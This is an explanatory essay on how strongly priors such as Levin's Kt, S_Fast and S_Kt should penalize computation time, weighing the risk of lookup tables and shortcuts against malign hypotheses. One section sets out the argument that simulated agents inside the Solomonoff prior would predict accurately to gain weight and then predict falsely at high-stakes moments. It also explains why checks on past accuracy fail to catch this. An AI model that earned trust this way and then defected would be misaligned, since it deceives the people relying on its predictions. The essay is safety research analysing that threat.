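# How strongly a prior should penalize computation time: memorization versus malign hypotheses

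## Why a prior would charge a hypothesis for its running time

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the weight each hypothesis carries before any data arrive. Most statisticians need a prior only over a short list of candidates or the values of a few parameters. In papers from 1964 and 1978, Ray Solomonoff sought a prior over every explanation that a computer could carry out. He treated each explanation as a program and gave shorter programs more weight. A speed prior also favors short programs, but it gives less weight to those that run for a long time.

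One reason to penalize running time is practical, since no physical computer can run every program to its end. The other reason is safety, because some very short programs do an astronomical amount of computation, enough to simulate whole worlds with goal-directed agents in them. Those agents might shape the program's predictions to suit themselves. A time penalty lowers a program's prior weight according to how much computation it uses, so it would count heavily against these programs. The right size for the penalty is much less clear, because a very large one favors programs that only store old answers.

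### Prediction by weighing programs

Suppose the data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is then a program that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. Its description length, L, is the program's length in bits. The Solomonoff prior gives the program a weight of 2^−L. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

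The formula comes from imagining that someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which gives any particular program of length L a 2^−L chance of being produced. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) derives the preference for short descriptions from only the assumption that a random program computed the world's history. Its weights differ slightly from the usual ones because it counts every piece of code that encodes a hypothesis, not just the shortest. Each program also has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another and the weights add up to at most 1.

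The learner uses Bayes' rule to update each program's weight, multiplying it by the probability that the program assigned to the observed symbols and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. To predict the next symbol, it averages the programs' predictions using the new weights.

Here is a small case with three programs and made-up lengths. The learner sees the eight symbols 01010101.

| Program | Length | Share before the data | Share after 01010101 | Prediction for the next symbol |
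|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 6 bits | 94.0% | 5.8% | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 10 bits | 5.9% | 92.8% | 0 |
| Alternate for eight symbols, then print only 1s | 16 bits | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1 |

The coin program gave these eight symbols a probability of 1/256, so its weight falls by a factor of 256 relative to the two programs that fit perfectly. The learner now assigns a probability of 95.7% to the next symbol being 0. If it is 0, the switching program's weight drops to zero.

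Before that moment, though, no amount of data could have distinguished the switching program from plain alternation, because they made identical predictions. The switching program had 1/64 of plain alternation's weight only because it was six bits longer.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) recounts that when a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions Solomonoff's method makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The method's weighted average always gives the true sequence at least the weight of the true program, 2^−L, where L is that program's length in bits. The probabilities the learner puts on wrong symbols, added up over the whole infinite sequence, therefore come to at most L × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. This bound limits the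 total error but not when it occurs, so a learner that makes one mistake at a critical moment can easily satisfy it.

The formula does not include running time. A loop that repeats 10^100 times has a shorter description than a loop that repeats some irregular 40-digit number of times, so the prior assigns the first loop a higher probability, even though it takes vastly longer to finish.

### The argument that this prior is malign

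Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that agents living inside short programs would control much of the Solomonoff prior's weight whenever someone used it for an important decision. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restated the argument with worked examples and a list of objections.

Several different programs could predict what a certain person will type next. One could simulate the person and the room around them. Another could simulate all of Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning, then locate the person and read off the keystrokes. A stranger program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and output the keystrokes from their simulation.

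Simulating a universe may well take fewer bits than simulating a room, because a universe can have simple starting conditions, while the present state of a room is very detailed. Locating the keyboard within the universe takes many more bits. Christiano made the same point about a camera. The laws of physics do not single out one sensor on one planet, so a program that reads the right sensor has to contain long directions for finding it. If the inhabitants of another universe do the searching themselves, the program that simulates them can leave the directions out.

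Xu compares this to an awkward programming language that makes the programmer type every character ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in it is to call the function that runs ordinary Python code and pass it a Python program, which removes whatever security the awkward language offered.

Xu estimates that a program for a universe with agents in it would be 10 to 1,000 bytes long. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Its shortest known implementations take a few bytes in a favorable language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop and 2 bytes for a rule that reads bits out of the grid, such as sampling one cell at long intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes. By comparison, the facts needed to identify one important decision made with one version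 of the prior might fill a megabyte. Xu acknowledges that the figure for the starting pattern is a guess, but even fifty times that figure would be small next to a megabyte.

Agents in such a universe might discover that their physics is simple and infer that their behavior affects the prior. They could then work out which places a short program would most likely read from and take control of them. They would output accurate predictions of the data in some other universe to gain weight. They could then give false predictions when doing so would benefit them, for instance when someone asks which program to write and run next.

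The agents could also choose their targets. Description length depends on the universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters every length by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. The agents would therefore concentrate on users whose machine makes the agents' universe simple to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. Ignoring everything else would give the agents an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits, which a program without agents would need as extra length.

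The switching program in the table was longer than one that just predicts well because its switch had to be written in. Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign doesn't need this extra code. It contains only the physics that produced the agents, and they arrive at the plan by reasoning about their situation. Agents with different goals might cancel one another out, but weight falls off exponentially with program length, so the simplest civilization with a stake in a given decision could outweigh the rest.

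Michael Cohen's main objection is that the agents would have no evidence about which part of their world determines the output, or how. In his version of the setup, a Turing machine simulates the world on its work tapes and writes predictions to a separate output tape that nothing in the world can observe. The instructions for writing output are independent of those that drive the physics, so for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0 there and is otherwise the same. Cohen concluded that sensible agents would not use resources trying to control the output. A program could force the right beliefs on them, but that would take extra bits.

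Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know how the output works, as long as they do better than the competition. Very few of the rules for reading bits out of a universe read one particular camera on Earth, and swapping 0s and 1s halves the camera's chances as well as theirs. The agents could write the same message in many places at once, such as extremely high-energy events, enormous structures or the cells where their universe began. A rule that decodes the message wrongly produces garbage that the data soon eliminate, rather than the opposite of the prediction they wanted. The agents could also choose at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of doing so, which would lower their weight by only about 7 bits.

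Late in the exchange, Cohen estimated 96 bits for the program with agents, including 40 for a correct guess about the output and 5 for the final betrayal. He estimated 30 bits for a program that picks out the same important data directly, without agents. He later cut the 40 to 25, which still leaves the program without agents 51 bits shorter, with about 2 × 10^15 times the prior weight. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the program with agents is shorter, because a signal that a civilization builds to be noticed should be easier to specify than "an important prediction". Nobody has measured any of these lengths, and an error of a few dozen bits could reverse the conclusion.

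Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, now takes the argument more seriously but still has many reservations. Wyeth's reason is that Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Any real predictor of our universe is part of it, so the omission looks like an error that an attacker might exploit. This falls well short of showing that the attack works, but it makes the prior an odd thing to trust with a high-stakes decision.

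### Agents in the data and agents behind the predictions

A good theory of human data has to include agents, because people are agents. To predict a con artist's letters, a hypothesis has to model the con artist, including the lies. Its prediction of a lie is correct if the lie appears in the letter. The con artist is trying to influence whoever receives the letter, not whoever uses the hypothesis.

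In a consequentialist hypothesis, an agent inside the program chooses the predictions to pursue its own goals. The hypothesis is malign if the agent predicts accurately so that the hypothesis gains weight, then predicts falsely to influence the world outside the program. A benign hypothesis can also contain many modeled people, as a simulation of Earth would, as long as nobody chooses its predictions to influence the user.

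One way to tell them apart is to imagine the agents learning that no one will ever look at the program's output. The con artist's letters and the predictions of them would stay the same, but the simulators in Xu's other universe would lose their reason to predict human typing.

Some consequentialist hypotheses might never turn malign. Christiano expected a fraction of the agents to keep predicting honestly forever. Xu is unsure that even agents who simply value good predictions are safe, because they might want to make our universe more predictable.

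The learner has no easy way to filter out malign hypotheses. If it threw out every program that contains agents, it would lose its models of people. Checking past accuracy does not help either, because a malign hypothesis makes accurate predictions before it starts making harmful ones. And if Christiano is right, description length favors the malign hypothesis.

### Running time as the weak point

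A malign hypothesis can be short, but it seems to take a long time to run. The program has to simulate its universe until life evolves there. The inhabitants then have to gain control of their surroundings, work out their own physics, and simulate other civilizations to find out who uses the prior and for what, all before they start on the predictions. Hardly any of this adds to the program's length. An instruction to start reading output after a huge number of time steps takes only a few bits, but the program still has to compute every step.

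The agents' own prediction work adds to the computation, because the program that contains them has to carry it out. A benign hypothesis could, in principle, do that work without simulating the universe around it, but its program would be longer because it would have to include the method of prediction. The choice between the two hypotheses therefore depends on the penalty strength, which is the number of bits of description length that a given amount of computation is equivalent to.

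Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malign hypothesis is 200 bits shorter than a benign one but takes 2^300 steps where the benign one takes 2^60. A penalty of one bit per doubling of running time adds 240 more bits to the malign hypothesis than to the benign one, so the prior favors the benign one by 40 bits. At half a bit per doubling, the penalty adds only 120 more bits, and the prior favors the malign one by 80.

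Computation time matters to the agents even where the prior ignores it. If they use computing power on other people's universes, they can't use it on things they value directly, and Xu notes that some might decide the project is not worth it. This is weak protection because the computing power required is largely fixed, the number of universes to influence may be huge, and some civilizations will have computing power to spare.

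A time penalty also falls on benign hypotheses. A program that simulates our whole universe from its beginning and reads off what is typed on one keyboard is benign, but far too slow. Under any serious penalty, the favored benign hypothesis would have to be a much faster theory of people, one that describes how they behave without tracking every particle. Whether such a theory is short enough to outweigh competing hypotheses is a large part of the problem.

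Xu thought that a speed prior might reduce the weight of agents, but that a universe with very fast agents could still receive the most weight. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argued that other priors besides Solomonoff's could carry the same danger. On Kosoy's account, the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilizations might be simulating the learner. A time penalty limits only the reasoning power. Kosoy warned against relying on that limit, since it may fail as systems grow more capable.

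The penalty can also be so strong that the prior favors memorization, and this requires no exotic assumptions. Suppose the data are multiplication problems with their answers, such as 347 × 28 = 9716. A program that does long multiplication is short and handles new problems, but it has to compute. A lookup table computes almost nothing, so a heavy enough penalty on computation makes the prior favor the table, even though it is longer and can't answer problems it hasn't stored. Shortcuts fall between the two. They are fast rules that fit the training data but fail outside it, such as a method that works only for numbers as small as the ones in the data.

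The usable range of penalty strengths consists of those at which a benign hypothesis that generalizes outweighs lookup tables, shortcuts and malign hypotheses. The definitions don't guarantee that such a range exists, because the penalty needed to push malign hypotheses below the benign one could be higher than the penalty at which lookup tables outweigh it.

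## The forms of the penalty and what is proved about prediction

Whether a usable range exists depends on the formula for the time penalty as well as its strength. Some formulas add a penalty for each doubling of running time, and others add one for each step. A third kind adds no penalty up to a limit and rules out every program that exceeds it. The main theorems about prediction concern the penalty per doubling.

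### Levin's Kt and the FAST algorithm

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined program length and running time in a single number. The Kt complexity of a string is the smallest value of L + log2 t among all programs that print it, where L is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds 1 to this sum, the same as adding one bit of length.

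A logarithmic penalty on running time is fairly small even for long computations. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives 47,176,870 steps as the longest run of any five-state Turing machine that eventually halts. The rules of such a machine fit in about 46 bits, and the running time adds 25.5 bits.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber adapted a search method of Levin's into an algorithm called FAST, which runs every possible program and gives short ones more time. In phase i, FAST runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits. So in phase 4, a 1-bit program gets 8 steps, a 2-bit program gets 4, a 3-bit program gets 2 and a 4-bit program gets 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs and halves the time for each, so every length gets the same total time.

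For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to print its string gets only 512 steps in phase 19, but finishes in phase 20, when it gets 1,024. Its L + log2 t is 19.97. In general, a program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least L + log2 t, so strings with low Kt appear early.

FAST restarts every program in each phase, but this wastes little time because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber shows that FAST prints any string as quickly as the string's fastest program would, up to a constant factor, but that factor is about 2^1001 for a 1,000-bit program.

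*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies the same trade-off between length and time to problem solving. It uses a distribution closely related to the speed prior to study how long a search takes to find a solution. Training on past data shortens the description of useful solutions, so the search reaches them sooner. The paper proves that the logarithm of this speed-up equals the information that the past data and the solution share.

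Schmidhuber turned FAST into a prior by postulating that the total prior probability of everything FAST cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the last, so he gave phase i a probability of 2^−i. Within a phase, each program of length L that finishes has a weight of 2^−L, as in the Solomonoff prior. The speed prior of a string is the sum of these contributions over all phases.

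### Two speed priors and their exchange rates

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, call Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast and rewrite it as a sum over programs. Up to a constant factor, each program that prints the data contributes 2^−2L/t. They introduce a variant, S_Kt, in which each program contributes 2^−L/t.

The 2L comes from counting length twice. A program first finishes in about phase L + log2 t, which has a probability of about 2^−L/t. The program's weight within that phase adds another factor of 2^−L. The program also finishes in every later phase, but its contribution halves each time, so the later phases together only double the total.

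Schmidhuber's sampling procedure, GUESS, makes the double penalty easier to see. It tosses a coin to choose a time budget, with each doubling of the budget half as likely, and then runs a program whose bits it also picks by coin toss. Whenever the program reads a new bit, the remaining budget halves. Each bit therefore adds one factor of 2 to the penalty because the coin must land the right way, and another because less time is left.

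S_Fast adds two units of penalty for each bit of length and one for each doubling of time, so a doubling counts as much as half a bit of length. Under S_Kt, it counts as much as a full bit. The two priors can therefore rank the same programs differently. Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2^60 steps, while program B has 120 bits and takes 2^30. Under S_Kt, the penalty is 160 for A and 150 for B, so B ranks higher. Under S_Fast, the penalty is 260 for A and 270 for B, so A ranks higher.

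The earlier example of a short but slow malign hypothesis used these same two rates. The malign hypothesis had less weight than the benign one at S_Kt's rate and more at S_Fast's.

A general version gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of 2^−L × t^−λ. This is the Solomonoff prior when λ = 0 and S_Kt when λ = 1. S_Fast uses the weight 2^−2L × t^−1, which is the square of the weight at λ = 1/2. It therefore trades length against time at the same rate as λ = 1/2, but squares the odds between any two programs.

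### Charges per step and hard limits

A per-step penalty multiplies a program's weight, 2^−L, by β for each of its t steps, giving 2^−L × β^t. The penalty in bits is c × t, where c = −log2 β. A hard limit leaves the weight at 2^−L for programs that take at most T steps and sets it to zero for the rest.

The table shows the penalty for computation time under each form, in bits of description length. The last column uses c = 2^−20 for the per-step penalty and T = 2^30 for the hard limit.

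| Weight of a program | Cost of going from t to 2t steps | Cost of going from 2^20 to 2^40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−L (Solomonoff) | 0 | 0 |
| 2^−L / t (S_Kt) | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| 2^−2L / t (S_Fast) | 1/2 bit | 10 bits |
| 2^−L × t^−λ | λ bits | 20λ bits |
| 2^−L × β^t | c × t bits | 1,048,575 bits |
| 2^−L up to T steps, then 0 | 0, or exclusion if 2t exceeds T | exclusion |

A penalty of c bits per step works much like a hard limit on running time, except that it takes effect gradually. A program that runs for fewer than 1/c steps loses less than one bit. At 1,000/c steps the penalty is 1,000 bits, and soon afterwards no plausible saving in length could offset it. A penalty per doubling of running time sets no such limit, because a program can always offset a longer run by being somewhat shorter.

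*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) penalizes memory use rather than time. The safety proof in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) depends on tuning β to exclude hypotheses that need a lot of memory. A prior could also penalize circuit size instead of time.

A hard limit on computation time can apply to each program or to the whole learner, with very different effects. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* considers the prior that results from stopping an approximation procedure after a fixed number of steps. One such procedure gives each n-bit program prefix a 2^−n share of the computing time. If the whole procedure stops after T steps, an L-bit program gets only about T × 2^−L of them, so a long program has much less time than a short one. The limit then removes every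 L-bit program that needs t steps if L + log2 t exceeds log2 T.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a small working prior of this general type. They enumerated 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a machine with only five kinds of instruction, and stopped each run after 1,024 steps. For some tasks they also penalized each program by the length of a code for its halting time. They used the Elias delta code, which takes 16 bits for 512 and 17 bits for 1,024. The penalty is thus roughly one bit per doubling of the halting time, plus a little extra to mark where the number ends.

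Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt, which needs no time limit chosen in advance, with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that fixes a polynomial bound on running time, such as n^3 steps for n symbols. Unlike S_Kt, Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time. But if the source of the data needs n^4 steps, a predictor built for n^3 may never learn it.

### Why time alone is not enough

A prior's weights must have a finite sum, or the learner cannot rescale them to add up to 1. Weighting programs by 1/t alone breaks this rule. For each of the 2^k strings of k bits, there is a program that stores the string and prints it, which might take about 10 steps per bit. At k = 20 the weights of these programs already add up to more than 5,000, and the sum keeps growing with k. A higher power of 1/t doesn't help, because 2^k eventually outgrows any power of k.

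A per-step penalty can work without a separate length penalty if it is strong enough. A program takes at least one step to read each of its bits, so a penalty of one bit or more per step adds up to at least one bit for each bit of the program's length.

The problem disappears when the weight includes 2^−L. These factors sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, and a time penalty can only reduce the sum.

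### Which machine and which measure of time

Changing the reference machine alters description lengths by at most a constant, but it can change running times by more. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with polynomial overhead, so t steps on one might become t^2 or t^3 on the other. Squaring the time doubles its logarithm, and therefore doubles the logarithmic penalty.

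This happens with ordinary Turing machines. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, recommends a machine with several work tapes, because a single tape can cause a quadratic slowdown. For a program that suffers the full slowdown, λ = 1 on the one-tape machine is equivalent to λ = 2 on the multi-tape machine. A program that never needs the extra tapes receives the same penalty on both machines for a given λ. The choice of machine can therefore change which hypothesis is favored, so a value of λ means little unless the machine is specified.

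A uniform slowdown does not change how programs compare if the penalty is λ bits per doubling of running time. If every program takes 1,000 times as many steps, each penalty grows by about 10λ bits. The same slowdown makes a per-step penalty 1,000 times as large for every program. Under a hard limit, it excludes programs that had used more than a thousandth of the allowed steps.

With the Solomonoff prior, more data eventually make up for an arbitrary choice of machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that two learners with different machines almost surely come to agree as they see more of the same data, because each learner's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it.

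Neth then shows that computable approximations lack this guarantee. For any computable prior, one can build a sequence by always choosing the next symbol to be one the prior makes less likely. The sequence is computable, yet the prior gives it probability zero. A prior based on a different machine might give the same sequence a positive probability, and the two priors may then move toward complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. The argument covers computable probability distributions in general, including a speed prior rescaled into one.

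Schmidhuber is more optimistic. *The New AI* argues that the speed prior still predicts well when the data come from another machine or an inefficient program, as long as the source obeys the postulate about time. The reason is again that the speed prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the source gives it. This seems to hold if one machine can simulate the other with a constant-factor slowdown, but with a polynomial slowdown the fraction can shrink as the string gets longer.

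There is also a choice between charging for total time, average time per symbol and the longest time spent on any one symbol. S_Kt and S_Fast use the total time needed to print the data so far. Consider a program that simulates a universe for 2^100 steps and then predicts quickly, and a rival that takes 2^20 steps for each symbol. After 2^20 symbols, with λ = 1, the charges are:

| Measure of time | Program with the long start | Steady rival | Difference |
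|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| Average per symbol | 80 bits | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| Maximum for one symbol | 100 bits | 20 bits | 80 bits |

The difference is the same whether the learner penalizes total or average time, and it shrinks by one bit each time the amount of data doubles, so a long start matters less as the learner sees more data. If the learner penalizes maximum time, the difference stays at 80 bits.

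### How little weight slow programs get

Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt meets Schmidhuber's postulate, because the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined prior probability of at most 1/t. Every program of length L that prints one of these strings takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^−L/t. The 2^−L factors add up to at most 1, so the contributions add up to at most 1/t. For t = 2^40, this bound is less than one in a trillion.

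This limit applies to strings that are hard to compute, so it does not directly limit slow programs that print easy strings. A malign hypothesis predicts the same data as a benign one for a while, and a fast program may be able to print those data. In that case, the relative weight of the malign and benign programs is what matters.

Another theorem compares the weights of fast and slow programs. Suppose an L-bit program prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, and g grows faster than f. The programs that take at least g(n) steps to print the same symbols have a combined weight of at most 2^L × f(n)/g(n) times the weight of the fast program. This factor goes to zero as n grows, so only the fastest programs matter in the long run. Schmidhuber proved the corresponding result for S_Fast.

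The factor of 2^L weakens the theorem considerably. If the fast program has 1,000 bits, the bound doesn't limit the slow programs' share until they take more than 2^1000 times as many steps. The theorem also doesn't cover programs that are slow only at the start. A simulated universe might need 2^300 steps before anyone in it begins to predict, then take a fixed number of steps for each symbol. Its total time grows no faster than that of an ordinary program that takes a fixed number of steps per symbol, so the theorem doesn't imply that its share vanishes.

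### The bound on prediction errors

The main theorem about S_Kt compares a learner that uses it with an ideal predictor that knows the true source of the data. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong symbol and 0 for a right one. If the ideal predictor's expected total loss over n symbols is E, the learner's expected total loss exceeds E by at most 2D + 2√(E × D), where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n.

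The theorem requires a source whose probabilities some program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The constants hidden in the bound depend on the source.

Suppose D is 100. If the ideal predictor makes no errors, the learner can expect at most 200 errors. If the ideal predictor makes 100,000 errors because the data are partly random, the learner can expect at most about 6,500 more than that. For the Solomonoff prior, D never exceeds a constant that depends on the source.

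The log n term comes from the time penalty. If an L-bit program prints the first n symbols of a deterministic sequence in n^k steps, S_Kt gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^−L/n^k. The probabilities that the learner puts on wrong symbols then add up to at most the negative natural logarithm of this number, which is L × ln 2 + k × ln n. The Solomonoff prior gives the same bound without the k × ln n term.

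Under the general form 2^−L × t^−λ, the same calculation gives L × ln 2 + λ × k × ln n. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n^2 steps to print a million symbols, the bounds are:

| λ | Bound on total probability given to wrong symbols |
|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 693 |
| 1 (S_Kt) | 721 |
| 10 | 969 |
| 36,000 | about 995,000 |

With a million symbols, even λ = 10 adds fewer than 300 to the bound. At λ = 36,000 the bound guarantees almost nothing, since a learner that was wrong every time would score a million. With 1,000 symbols, the bound for λ = 10 is 831, which allows the learner to be wrong most of the time. So the strongest penalty that still leaves a useful guarantee depends on the amount of data.

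For a random source, the program needs about −log2(p) extra bits to stand in for the coin tosses that produced the data, where p is the probability that the source gave those data. S_Kt penalizes these bits once, which matches the improbability of the data, so D stays at the order of log n.

S_Fast penalizes those bits twice, so the bound on D includes the source's entropy, a measure of its randomness. For a fair coin, the entropy grows in proportion to n, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues did prove a logarithmic bound on S_Fast's errors for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. They suspect that the S_Kt result fails for S_Fast on random sources, but they left this open. Human behavior is at least partly unpredictable to any feasible program, so S_Fast has no useful guarantee in the case that matters here.

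This can be avoided by weighing hypotheses that output probabilities, instead of programs that print one exact string. Filan and colleagues suggest a mixture of such hypotheses, each discounted by its computation time. The coin tosses are then no longer part of the program, so counting length twice in the penalty would only double a constant. They note that similar loss bounds follow for sources computable in polynomial time, but leave open how long the mixture would take to compute.

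A per-step penalty on total time fits badly with this proof. A program that spends 100 steps on each symbol incurs another 100c bits of penalty per symbol, so its weight shrinks exponentially with n. Filan and colleagues point out that an exponential discount is too much, because even the fair-coin distribution, which never learns anything, gives any string of n symbols at least 2^−n times the probability that any other source gives it.

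Penalizing the maximum time per symbol avoids this. The program's prior weight then stays fixed at 2^−L × β^100, however much data arrives. Cohen and colleagues rely on the result that predictions converge to the truth whenever the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight. A smaller β delays this convergence but does not prevent it, provided the learner's hypotheses include the true one.

### How long a speed prior takes to compute

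No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly or approximate it to a known accuracy. An algorithm can approximate S_Fast and S_Kt as closely as one likes, but it may take an impractical amount of time. Filan and colleagues give these results for a string of n symbols:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time that suffices for any string | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Time that suffices if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | polynomial in n | exponential in n |
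| Can polynomial time suffice for every string? | No | No |

The approximation runs FAST for k phases and adds up the contributions it finds. For S_Fast, all the remaining phases together add at most 2^−k, which is less than one part in a million after 20 phases. For S_Kt, programs of k + 1 bits could together add up to 1/(k+1), since there could be 2^(k+1) of them, each with a weight of up to 2^−(k+1)/(k+1). After 20 phases, the bound on what is missing is still about 5%. With S_Kt, the learner may need exponentially many phases to get an accurate answer, and each phase takes twice as long as the previous one.

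The proof that S_Kt cannot be closely approximated in polynomial time uses the contrary sequence from Neth's argument. If a program could closely approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, another program could use it to print, at each step, the symbol to which the approximation assigns lower probability. That sequence would also take polynomial time to compute, so by the theorem above the learner would make at most about log n errors on it. But the sequence is constructed so that the learner is wrong about every symbol, which is a contradiction.

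S_Kt therefore has the better prediction theorem and the worse computing cost. Filan and colleagues do not know how far either result could improve.

### Why a few harmful errors can remain

As with the Solomonoff prior, a bound on total loss does not restrict when the errors occur or depend on how serious they are. A wrong letter in a shopping list and a wrong dose in a prescription each add at most 1 to the total loss.

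For the 1,000-bit program and the million symbols, the bound for S_Kt was 721. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 1,000 times as much weight as the benign one when it predicts falsely, so the learner gives 99.9% probability to the wrong symbol. When the true symbol arrives, the malign hypothesis loses all its weight. The error adds about 6.9 to the negative logarithm that the bound is based on, so the bound allows about 104 such errors, each from a different hypothesis. The theorem doesn't imply that any of these errors will happen, but it is consistent with all of them happening on important questions.

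Unlike the Solomonoff prior's allowance, this one also grows with the data. In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of symbols adds 4.6 to it.

A predictor's observed behavior gives little warning of how much more loss it can incur. Ozelim and Zenil prove that any mixture of deterministic programs that gives the true one a positive weight has a fixed limit on its cumulative loss, and they measured language models' cumulative loss for comparison with such a limit. It exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% of 23,998 test sequences. The sequences were too short to rule out a mixture with a higher limit, because any finite loss is compatible with a high enough limit.

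### What a speed prior expects from further computation

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (May 2026) consider the shortest program that prints a given string within a limited number of steps. Raising the limit may allow a shorter program, and each reduction in length is compression progress. They study how much more progress a learner with a speed prior expects if it keeps computing, given the progress so far.

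Under the Solomonoff prior, the expected further progress falls exponentially with the gap since the last reduction. Under the speed prior, it is approximately zero, even soon after a reduction. A learner using the speed prior in effect treats the shortest program found so far as final, because any shorter one would take so long to run that the prior gives it almost no weight.

The size of this effect comes partly from how the proof measures time. It uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any computable function, so one step on this scale can multiply the running time so much that even a logarithmic penalty becomes overwhelming. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say the effect is milder for more realistic running times.

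They checked this by running every program up to a certain size in three simple systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs for 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters, 34 million for Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes according to a fixed rule, and 2.3 billion in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. The speed prior's bias against long running times was weaker than in the theory. The speed prior differed least from the Solomonoff prior in Rule 110, because no program there finishes very quickly.

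The theorem describes strings drawn at random from the prior, so it shows what the learner assumes about its data rather than what real data contain. That assumption can be wrong for human writing. For example, a web page might list digits of π starting from the trillionth place, which have a short description but take a long time to compute. With a strong enough time penalty, a learner would give more weight to a program that stores those digits than to one that calculates them.

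## What goes wrong when the penalty is too strong

Too strong a time penalty can favor fast rules that happen to fit the training data. These are a more realistic problem than lookup tables, the best-known result, because a logarithmic penalty produces lookup tables only at extreme settings.

### When a lookup table beats a rule

Suppose that a rule and a lookup table both reproduce the training data exactly. Their lengths in bits are L_rule and L_table, and their running times are t_rule and t_table. With a penalty of λ bits per doubling of running time, the table has more weight than the rule when

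λ × (log2 t_rule − log2 t_table) > L_table − L_rule

The left side is the time penalty that the table avoids. The right side is the extra length it needs.

A table of a million bits is 990,000 bits longer than a rule of 10,000 bits. At λ = 1, the rate in Levin's Kt, the prior penalizes each doubling of runtime by one bit, so the table outweighs the rule only if the rule runs more than 2^990,000 times as long. At S_Fast's rate of half a bit per doubling, the factor is 2^1,980,000. A rule that ran a billion times as long as the table would lose only about 30 bits at λ = 1.

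The same condition shows how large λ would have to be in an ordinary case. To store a problem like 347 × 28 = 9716, a table needs about 10 bits for the first factor, 7 for the second and 17 for the product, so a million bits hold about 29,400 problems. If a lookup takes 50 steps and the rule, long multiplication, takes 550, the rule runs 11 times as long, or 3.46 doublings. The table gets more prior weight than the rule only if λ is above 286,000.

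The 50-step figure assumes a machine that can jump straight to an entry. A Turing machine has to move its tape past up to a million bits of other entries. The table could then be slower than the rule, in which case no time penalty would favor it.

The λ above which the prior favors the table over the rule also rises with more data, because each new problem adds 34 bits to the table and none to the rule, while the ratio of their running times stays the same. This fits the logarithmic error bound that Filan and colleagues proved for S_Kt, since a learner that only stored old answers would make errors in proportion to the number of new problems.

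A logarithmic penalty favors stored answers when there are few of them and each one takes an enormous computation. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule spends 2^100 steps on each yes-or-no answer, while a table stores each answer in one bit. At λ = 1, the prior penalizes the rule's running time by 100 bits more than the table's, so it favors the table until there are about 1,100 answers. With no time penalty, it would favor the table until there were 1,000.

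### Penalties per step

If the penalty is c bits for each step, the table wins when

c × (t_rule − t_table) > L_table − L_rule

In the multiplication example, the rule takes 500 more steps than the table on each of 29,400 problems, or 14.7 million more in total. The table scores better once c exceeds 0.067, about one bit for every 15 steps, which corresponds to a β below 0.954. If c is above 0.068, the table still scores better however many problems are added, because each one adds 34 bits to the table and 500c bits, which is more than 34, to the rule's penalty.

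If the learner instead penalizes only the longest time spent on any one answer, the rule's extra penalty is 500c bits in total, and c would have to exceed 1,980 for the learner to prefer the table. A hard limit of fewer than 550 steps per answer excludes the rule no matter how long the table is.

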